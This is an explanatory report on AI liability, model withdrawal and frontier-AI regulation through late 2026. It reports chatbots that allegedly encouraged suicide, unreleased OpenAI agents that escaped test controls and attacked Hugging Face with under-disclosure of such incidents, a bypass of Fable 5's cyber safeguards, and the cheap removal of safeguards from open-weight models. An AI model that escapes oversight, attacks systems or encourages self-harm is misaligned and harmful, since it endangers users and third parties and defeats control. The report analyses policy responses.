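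The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025 after his suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and discussed suicide with him at length. They also said OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without ending the conversations. If so, OpenAI had evidence of the danger that his parents lacked. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

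OpenAI both trained the model and ran the chatbot, so the Raines, unlike Garcia, did not need to look for a richer company behind the deployer. They argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

On 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered that their case and others like it proceed together. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. Coordination lets families share the work of obtaining OpenAI's documents, which few could afford to do alone. In November the families were still waiting to learn whether the company would be held legally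 responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

In one week in October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private claimants sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Many of the states' claims resembled those Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media.

In a separate Florida case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a 2025 university shooting. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A court that accepted this argument could still hold OpenAI responsible for harm to its own users.

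In August 2025 Reuters reported that leaked internal rules from Meta allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Two weeks later it said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm or suicide with them. Garcia and the Raines had to argue about what a company should have foreseen, whereas Meta had written down the behaviour it would accept.

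On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Meta owns Instagram, so the orders went to six corporate groups, of which only Character Technologies was small. The FTC used its power to study industries, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

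### Companion apps that drew less attention

Other small companies sell similar chatbots. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks talking to a character on an app called Chai. His widow blamed the chatbot. The company added a message telling users where to find help. The death did not lead to a case like Garcia's, and Chai was not among the companies that received an FTC order in 2025.

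Part of the reason may be that Chai had no wealthy company behind it. It built its chatbot on GPT-J, an open-weight model from the non-profit group EleutherAI. A family that traced the fault to the model's supplier would have found another organisation with little money.

Tests suggest that other chatbot services had risks similar to Character.AI's. In April 2025 Common Sense Media examined Character.AI and two smaller services, Nomi and Replika, and judged all three too dangerous for anyone under 18. Two months earlier, MIT Technology Review had reported that a Nomi chatbot encouraged a user to kill himself. The user was testing the chatbot and was not in danger. The company defended its reluctance to censor it.

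Italy's privacy regulator fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to check users' ages, and US senators questioned the company along with Character.AI and Chai. Small companies can therefore face scrutiny without a lawsuit, but it is harder to know whether they respond. Nobody has published a comparison of these apps before and after 2025 that would show whether the cases against Character.AI made them safer.

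A California law that took effect in January 2026 lets people injured by violations of its companion chatbot rules sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law gives families a clearer claim. It also covers small companies, but they may not have the money to pay.

### California's case over experimental models

The families' cases concern products that people chose to use. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over unreleased models, after agents running on them attacked Hugging Face in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards and supervision when it tested models it knew to be dangerous.

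The complaint relies on two laws that do not require an injured customer. One prohibits unfair business practices, and California says OpenAI broke it by misleading the public about its precautions. The other concerns *public nuisance*, meaning interference with rights a whole community shares. The state claims OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who depends on internet-connected computers.

The dispute also concerns how OpenAI detects and discloses incidents. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. OpenAI had said in August that it was isolating its tests more strictly and monitoring them more closely.

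OpenAI can afford to pay, but the penalties may be too small to influence it. California wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements to many customers as separate violations. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter far more than the fines, especially if a judge can check whether OpenAI complies.

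### Whether developers should pay even if they were careful

Strict liability for AI companies gained support in late 2026 after several incidents with uncontrolled agents. It has an advantage over negligence, which requires someone to find out what a company did and decide what it should have done. California can demand documents and still complains that OpenAI gave it mostly public or redacted material, and an ordinary family would have much more trouble getting evidence. Under strict liability, the company would have to decide how much testing was worthwhile, because it would pay for the harm however careful it had been.

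There are also good reasons to doubt the idea. Kahn warns that it might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. In a catastrophic accident, even OpenAI could be unable to pay the damages. A developer of open-weight models might stop releasing them if it had to pay for all the harm people did with the copies.

The risk that model developers will enter their customers' markets matters most for how AI reaches people. If OpenAI had to pay for injuries caused by any toy that used its models, it might check toy makers more carefully, raise their fees or refuse to supply them. It might also decide that making its own toy was safer than trusting a small company. Strict liability could therefore improve safety while leaving more of the market to large companies.

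Insurance could help where a company can't pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can act as private regulators by inspecting a company, charging it more if it is careless or refusing to cover it. But insurance also protects the company from the cost of its mistakes, which can make it less careful. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the argument, although he says his employer did not fund the research.

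Shavell's example shows why inspection matters. The firm with $4 million spends only $1 million on care when it can cause $100 million of harm. Suppose the law requires it to insure against the full amount. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is and bases the price on that, the firm does best by spending $9 million on care and $10 million on insurance. It would then need to earn more than $19 million from its product, and many small firms would leave the market. If the insurer charges everyone the same price without checking, the firm has no financial reason to spend anything on care.

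Trout expects insurance to do less for ordinary product accidents, because customers already avoid products they know are unsafe. He sees more potential for insurance against catastrophes that harm outsiders, such as an attack by escaped agents. For these he recommends a narrow insurance requirement for a few major developers, with a specialised insurer that they might own jointly. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone. Critics point out that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or rewarded companies for superficial compliance. Insurers would also have little past experience to help them price an AI catastrophe.

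The proposal would do little for people harmed by a small companion app or a talking toy. They would need a different rule, perhaps one requiring every company that offers chatbots to children to carry a basic amount of insurance.

### The European rule from 9 December

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a form of strict liability to products, including AI systems, placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, so a family in Garcia's position could bring a claim under it.

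It also lets a court order a company to disclose relevant documents, and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can sometimes also presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes either one excessively difficult to prove.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's European representative, and in some circumstances an online marketplace. This could help someone injured by a toy from an unknown foreign maker. But if every responsible company is insolvent, the directive allows but does not require governments to compensate the victim. It also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

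The directive would still not cover several harms in the earlier cases. The BBC could not use it to claim for reputational damage from Apple's false headlines, and a woman shown undressed in an image would need to prove a medically recognised injury. It is also too early to tell whether the directive will make companies test software more carefully.

### Did money attract lawsuits, and did lawsuits improve products?

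The choice of defendants supports the prediction that plaintiffs will pursue wealthier companies. Families sued Google as well as Character.AI, and families, states and other claimants have sued OpenAI. Smaller companion apps have faced few comparable cases.

Wealth can't be the whole explanation, though. Pew found that about 15 times as many American adults used ChatGPT as Character.ai, but OpenAI faces less than three times as many coordinated cases as Character.AI settled. Character.AI therefore had five or six times as many cases per adult user. The comparison is rough because it leaves out teenagers, who were at the centre of the Character.AI cases, and suits outside these two groups. Still, it suggests that claimants also respond to how harmful they believe a product is, or to a wealthy company backing it.

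The companies did change their products after legal and public pressure:

| Company | Pressure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, 22 October 2024 | Messages directing users to suicide-prevention help, announced the same day |
| Character.AI | Second lawsuit, 9 December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, announced 12 December 2024 |
| Character.AI | FTC order and three lawsuits, September 2025 | Ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, announced 29 October 2025 and in force by 25 November |
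| OpenAI | Raine lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | Parental controls, 29 September 2025 |
| Meta | Reuters report, 14 August 2025 | Training to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers, announced 29 August 2025 |

The dates can't prove that lawsuits caused the changes. Building a separate model takes time, so Character.AI must have started work on its version for teenagers before the second case. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) also reported that the company was under pressure from regulators when it announced the ban. Meta acted after a news report, without waiting for a lawsuit.

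Character.AI announced its most important change, a ban on chats with teenagers, 372 days after Garcia sued, although it ran the service itself and could have stopped the chats at any time. Google took one day to remove its image button, but Character.AI's ban probably cost far more because teenagers were a valuable part of its audience.

The ban also goes against the simplest version of the judgment-proof theory. Character.AI had much less to lose than OpenAI, yet it banned open-ended chats with minors, while OpenAI kept ChatGPT open to teenagers and added controls. Character.AI acted only after the families who brought the first cases had lost their children, and its survival may have depended on ending its legal troubles. For a company in that position, the threat of losing $50 million can be as powerful as the threat of losing billions.

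## Models that can be withdrawn and models that cannot

Character.AI controlled its own service, but many companies that sell AI products rely on another company to host the model. If the host withdraws the model, every product built on it is affected, whatever the sellers want. But a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model from a seller that runs a downloaded copy, even if the model proves dangerous.

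In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, treats the government's new role as de facto licensing. Such a letter could not have removed the Chinese models that many American companies were running on their own servers.

### Withdrawal in about four hours

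On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a government letter received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and one other Anthropic model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

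Customers who used the models through other companies also lost access. At 9.26 pm, about four hours after the letter, Amazon's cloud division posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to the copy in Pingoru's *Amazon Bedrock — N. Virginia* (2026). GitHub (2026) had added Fable 5 to its Copilot coding assistant on launch day, and suspended the model across all Copilot products on 12 June.

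This was much faster than Anthropic's repair of Claude in 2025, when the fix for one bug took 30 days to deploy and longer to finish installing. A host can withdraw a model just by no longer accepting requests for it, but to repair one, engineers have to find the fault, test a correction and install it on every platform.

Anthropic brought both models back on 1 July, 19 days after the order, although only some Mythos 5 users regained access at first. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said Fable 5 would return first on the company's own services and then, "as quickly as possible", on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A startup that rented Fable 5 through a cloud company lost it on the same evening as everyone else but could expect to wait longer to get it back.

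### An export rule applied to a chatbot

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company in confidence that it now needs a licence to export something. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). A letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said the letters also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global).

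Using a chatbot may not count as an export. US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Fable 5's users never receive the model. They send questions and get answers, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the server. The bureau had earlier classified cloud computing as a service that the export rules did not cover.

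The government could argue that access to a model is as good as a copy because of *distillation*, in which a rival asks the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay, this argument would probably fail because the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

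Rozenshtein considers the government's legal case plausible, but thinks it is strongest for the weights and much less clear for remote use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted existing law covered it.

The government's legal authority is therefore clearest over the models that are hardest to withdraw. Export controls apply most clearly to a file of weights, but nobody can retrieve a file that thousands of people have already downloaded. The government's authority to order a hosted model switched off is less certain, although switching one off is easy.

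### What Amazon found

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the concern with senior officials, according to media accounts summarised in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. The technique had revealed a few vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

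Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks and reported that many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese company known for open-weight models. If Anthropic is right, the order removed an ability from one product while many others still had it, including some that nobody could recall.

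Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the government did not publish evidence against it. Kessler said the government based the order on its own assessment of the risk. Without seeing that assessment, outsiders can't tell whether the order prevented serious attacks or only interrupted ordinary work.

Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company says the classifier stops the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The problem therefore still affected Fable 5's users after the model returned, though blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of failing.

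Amazon's part in the case shows how a large distributor can add a safety check. It resold the model and had the expertise to test it, whereas its marketplace business had left the testing of talking toys to consumer groups. But Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, so one company funded the developer, ran and sold its models, tested them and warned the government about them. Even if Amazon's findings were correct, they may have carried more weight in Washington than the same findings from a small research group would have.

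### The companies that lost the model

Eleven days after the order, Legion LegalTech, a small American company, sued the government. It makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases. The software depends on Anthropic's models, and the company's development team includes Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not regain competitive ground lost during the suspension, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

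MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion also told the court Fable 5 was "integral to building and operating its platform". The claim is hard to assess, because the model had been on sale for only three days and Opus 4.8 remained available. Legion could presumably have gone back to whatever it was using the week before. Its stronger argument is that rivals with access to an equally good model from another company could pull ahead.

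The order may have done more damage to some of the people working on safety. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few public bodies able to test the most advanced models, was evaluating these two when the central withdrawal ended its access along with everyone else's. CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on US-European relations, argues that the order also hurt people who used the models to protect computer systems.

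Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". This is probably the number who had access to it rather than the number who used it, since it had been out for three days. Nobody has published a count of the businesses affected.

Government orders rarely cause the loss of a model, but dependence on one host also causes ordinary outages. On 30 July, GitHub's *Copilot model Claude Fable 5 experiencing elevated errors* (2026) attributed reduced access to Fable 5 to a problem at its model provider. GitHub had to work with that provider to resolve the fault. It belongs to Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, but its size did not protect it on either occasion. Its users could still choose another model from Copilot's menu, while a startup that had built its product around one model would have had more to change.

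### Chinese models on American servers

Airbnb and DoorDash are large companies with established products, but some of their AI depends on models that a developer cannot withdraw. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China found in a joint report on 20 November that open-weight models from China were already in wide use across the American economy. The two committees' Republican chairmen said companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American models.

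IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives some of the report's details. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 in computing and operation.

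Neither company had paid the models' developers or signed a commercial agreement with them. Estimates based on spending, like those that put startups ahead in business applications, therefore miss much of this use. The lack of a contract also makes users harder to reach when something goes wrong. Anthropic knew which cloud companies to contact on 12 June, but Alibaba may not know who has downloaded Qwen. The House Homeland Security Committee adds that a company can adapt and rename a model, then build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A customer who heard of a fault in Qwen might not realise that it affected a product they used.

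Airbnb can still protect its own users, because it hosts its own copy of the model and could turn off the assistant as quickly as Google removed a button from Google Earth. But this would not affect DoorDash or anyone else with a copy.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) overstated how long the committees thought removing the models would take. It said their report warned of several years and billions of dollars if the models took root. In the report's foreword, those figures describe earlier foreign technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE equipment that Congress spent $5 billion to replace in American phone networks. The foreword says that tracing copies of AI models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment, but that replacing them "can take months of work".

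DoorDash's evidence supports the shorter estimate. DoorDash said one model could take six months to replace, but that model was embedded in a larger system, so it was probably among the harder ones to replace. A company that needs six months to replace a model safely may keep using a faulty one in the meantime, as some hospitals kept using Epic's first sepsis model.

The committees' main concern is dependence on China rather than whether open-weight models are safe. The report recommends that the United States build competitive open-weight models. That would reduce China's influence over American companies, but a dangerous American model would be just as impossible to recall as a Chinese one.

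### Safeguards that a downloaded copy can lose

Anthropic could sell Fable 5 to the public because it kept the model on servers that it controlled or whose operators it could instruct. Its classifiers filtered what passed between users and the model, and Anthropic could change them after launch. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without any such filter, and can also undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

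Developers of open-weight models therefore have a reason to limit the knowledge in a model before they publish it. For example, they might leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. The model could still use its general programming skill to produce some of what an attacker needs, and someone with suitable examples might be able to train the missing knowledge back in.

A developer could also offer a new model only on its own servers for a few weeks before publishing the weights. Outsiders would then have time to test the model while the developer could still withdraw it.

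The danger now extends to open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that in September a leading American developer found that an open-weight model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer rated it comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may be biased, since American AI companies compete with Zhipu, but the US government's standards institute also identified the model as the most capable open-weight one for cyberattacks so far.

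The same report describes attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public accounts, the attacker used an open-source tool with a DeepSeek model. If the attacker was running a downloaded copy, DeepSeek could not have cut off access to it.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can work at certain chokepoints even though developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A government might, for example, order cloud companies to stop renting out a particular model. That would cut off customers who lack computers powerful enough to run it themselves, but an attacker with a private server could keep using it.

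### How a fix reaches a copy of OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the open-source AI agent that people run on their own machines, began as one independent developer's project. The program carries out tasks, but the AI model directing it can come from elsewhere. A user might connect it to Claude over the internet or to an open-weight model on the same computer.

The model and the program differ in who can withdraw or repair them. If a user had chosen Fable 5, Anthropic's withdrawal of the model on 12 June would have stopped the agent from using it, wherever the program was running. But if someone finds a security flaw in the program, neither Anthropic nor OpenClaw's developers can repair every copy. The developers can publish a corrected version, which protects only the people who install it.

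If 100,000 people run the program and 80 per cent install a security fix within a week, 20,000 remain exposed. They may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. Some owners may have altered their copies so much that the update no longer works. Others may have forgotten that an agent is still running with access to their email. The time from report to published fix is the easiest figure for a developer to advertise, but it is a poor measure of how long these people remain at risk.

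OpenClaw has one advantage over Meta's centrally hosted Muse agent, because anyone can read OpenClaw's code and look for flaws without a company's permission or a leak from its employees. Publishing the code makes faults easier to find but doesn't help fixes reach users, so an open-source agent can have better incident visibility than a platform's agent but worse rollback.

| Where the model or program runs | Example | Who can stop it | What remains |
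|---|---|---|---|
| On servers the developer controls | Fable 5 in Anthropic's own app | Anthropic | No working access for users |
| On a reseller's cloud | Fable 5 through Amazon | Amazon, including at Anthropic's request | No working access for that cloud's customers |
| On a deployer's own servers | Qwen at Airbnb | Airbnb, for its own product | Every other copy |
| On a user's machine | OpenClaw | The user | Every copy whose owner does nothing |

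### Who holds the switch

Fast withdrawal is valuable only if whoever orders it has good reasons. The Commerce Department's letter gave Anthropic no specific details of the danger. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. It was also already in court with Anthropic over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. None of this proves that the government acted out of hostility, but hostility is hard to rule out because the letter is secret.

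The order also seems to have influenced companies that received no such order. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that OpenAI could hardly treat the request as voluntary after what had happened to Anthropic. Conner, who works for this liberal think tank, fears that a president could use the same power to favour a friendly company or give one political party early access to a model.

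Conner's article calls for Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Better rules of this kind would still apply mainly to hosted models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration excluded open models from its framework for advanced AI. A company worried about losing access to its model overnight could therefore protect itself by downloading one from Moonshot or Alibaba.

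CEPA says Chinese competitors gained ground during the June shutdown, but it is unclear how many customers switched because of it. The House investigation attributes the adoption of Chinese models to price, flexibility and performance. If fear of another shutdown becomes a further reason, withdrawing models too freely will leave fewer people using models that can be withdrawn. Legion could have kept working through June on a downloaded model, but if that model had turned out to be dangerous, its developer could only have asked Legion to delete it.

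## Laws and pledges that cover only the largest developers

The Commerce Department used a power designed for exports when it wanted Fable 5 offline, but three American states and the EU have laws written for AI. Each puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on the few companies that train the most powerful ones. These include incumbent platforms such as Google and new large AI developers such as OpenAI. Small companies that rent or download a model for their products mostly fall outside these rules, even if it is one of the most powerful.

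### Who the laws cover and what they owe

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill in 2024 and then asked a group of experts to suggest a policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

The law has two thresholds, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A company is a *frontier developer* if it uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, counting later fine-tuning. 10,000 chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that number. A frontier developer is a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

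Affiliates are companies under the same control. They are counted together, so a rich company can't escape the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. xAI and X are affiliates because Elon Musk controls both. A deal like Google's with Character.AI, in which the founders moved to Google but the startup stayed separate, might not make the two companies affiliates.

Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Normally every three months, it must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally.

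SB 53 allows fines only against large developers. A company that trains an enormous model before it has much revenue must still report incidents, but the law sets no fine if it fails to.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds as California's law and imposes largely the same duties. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days. Large developers must also register with the state, name their main owners and share the cost of running the office that supervises them. The office can add reporting requirements without a new law.

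The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also has a 72-hour deadline and adds a compulsory annual audit.

The EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and the European Commission can designate other models as posing it. The provider of such a model has to test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. Providers of less powerful general-purpose models mainly have to supply documentation, and many open-source models are exempt from part of that requirement.

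| Rules | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside check | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027 |
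| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | 72 hours | Annual independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Providers above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission | Without undue delay | The Commission can evaluate a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

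A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that only just passes $500 million. It is a tiny expense for the richest developers, so publicity may deter them more than the money.

### An attack that nobody had to report

A short deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident. All three states use almost the same definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

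- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

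The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED, and one of the models behind it was an unreleased system more capable than any OpenAI was selling. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California office that receives reports under SB 53, told a state hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under that law. Mission Local noted that the details of the attack came from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

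Snow's conclusion is easy to understand, since nobody is known to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth situation comes closest, but escaping a test environment doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so their shorter deadline would not have led to a report either.

Most of the harms in the earlier cases would also fall outside it. Kumma's advice about knives is not known to have injured anyone, and Grok's digitally undressed images of people caused no physical injury. A teenager died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, but the death was not obviously caused by a developer losing control of its model. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and can include serious harm to one person's health or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

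Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little. The states exempt these reports from their public-records laws and will publish anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because the laws cover so few companies, officials may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep the summaries anonymous.

### The same accident at three companies

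Suppose an AI agent runs the machines in a warehouse in 2027. It ignores a command to stop and locks out the supervisor, and a worker breaks an arm. The state laws don't define "loss of control", but the incident would probably qualify if the agent ran on a frontier model. The last column of the table covers the same accident in Europe.

| Where the accident happens | California | New York and Illinois | EU rules for general-purpose models |
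|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer testing its own agent | The developer reports within 15 days | The developer reports within 72 hours | The developer reports without undue delay if the model has systemic risk, is on the EU market and caused a serious injury |
| A small firm renting that developer's model | The developer reports if it finds out | The developer reports if it finds out | The developer reports if it finds out and the same conditions apply |
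| A small firm running a downloaded open-weight model | Probably no report | Probably no report | Probably no report |

At the large developer, the engineers who see the accident work for the company that has to report it. If other workers were in imminent danger, the American laws would also require the company to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The small firm that rents the model doesn't have to report the accident under any of these rules, because it didn't train a model. The developer has to report incidents involving its models wherever they happen, but its deadline starts only when it learns enough about the accident. The developer's records might show that the agent refused a command but not that anyone was hurt. Its contracts can require customers to report accidents, but the small firm might fear losing access to the model if it did.

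With a downloaded model, the developer doesn't even have those records. The developer may also have used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, in which case the American laws don't apply to it. The small firm doesn't become a frontier developer by fine-tuning the model, because California and New York count only the computing power a company has used itself. European guidance treats a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computation used to train the original.

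The injured worker could still report the incident to the state, because all three American laws let the public do so. But officials must review developers' reports, while they can choose whether to review the public's. The worker would also have to know that the warehouse system contained a frontier model, and the system's maker may not have disclosed that.

### Auditors and what they can see

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. California's SB 53 does require an anonymous channel through which employees can report dangers, with the same monthly updates for the person reporting as the Illinois law. The law firm is therefore wrong to say that Illinois goes beyond California by requiring such a channel.

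From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The state is also entitled only to a redacted copy.

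The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and examines its internal controls, but isn't required to decide whether the model is safe. A developer that sets lenient risk thresholds and meets them could pass, much as Epic's sepsis model performed well under Epic's own definition of sepsis. The requirement is still useful because a company that promises a test and then skips it would now have to explain that to someone outside the company.

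Other governments are considering audits. A bipartisan federal draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has told its officials to study a similar system.

### A pledge to the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is just Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The later commitments list Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI.

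The two-page accord sets out four layers of checks, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check them again. A committee of independent directors should then receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

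The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each company is supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting about compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

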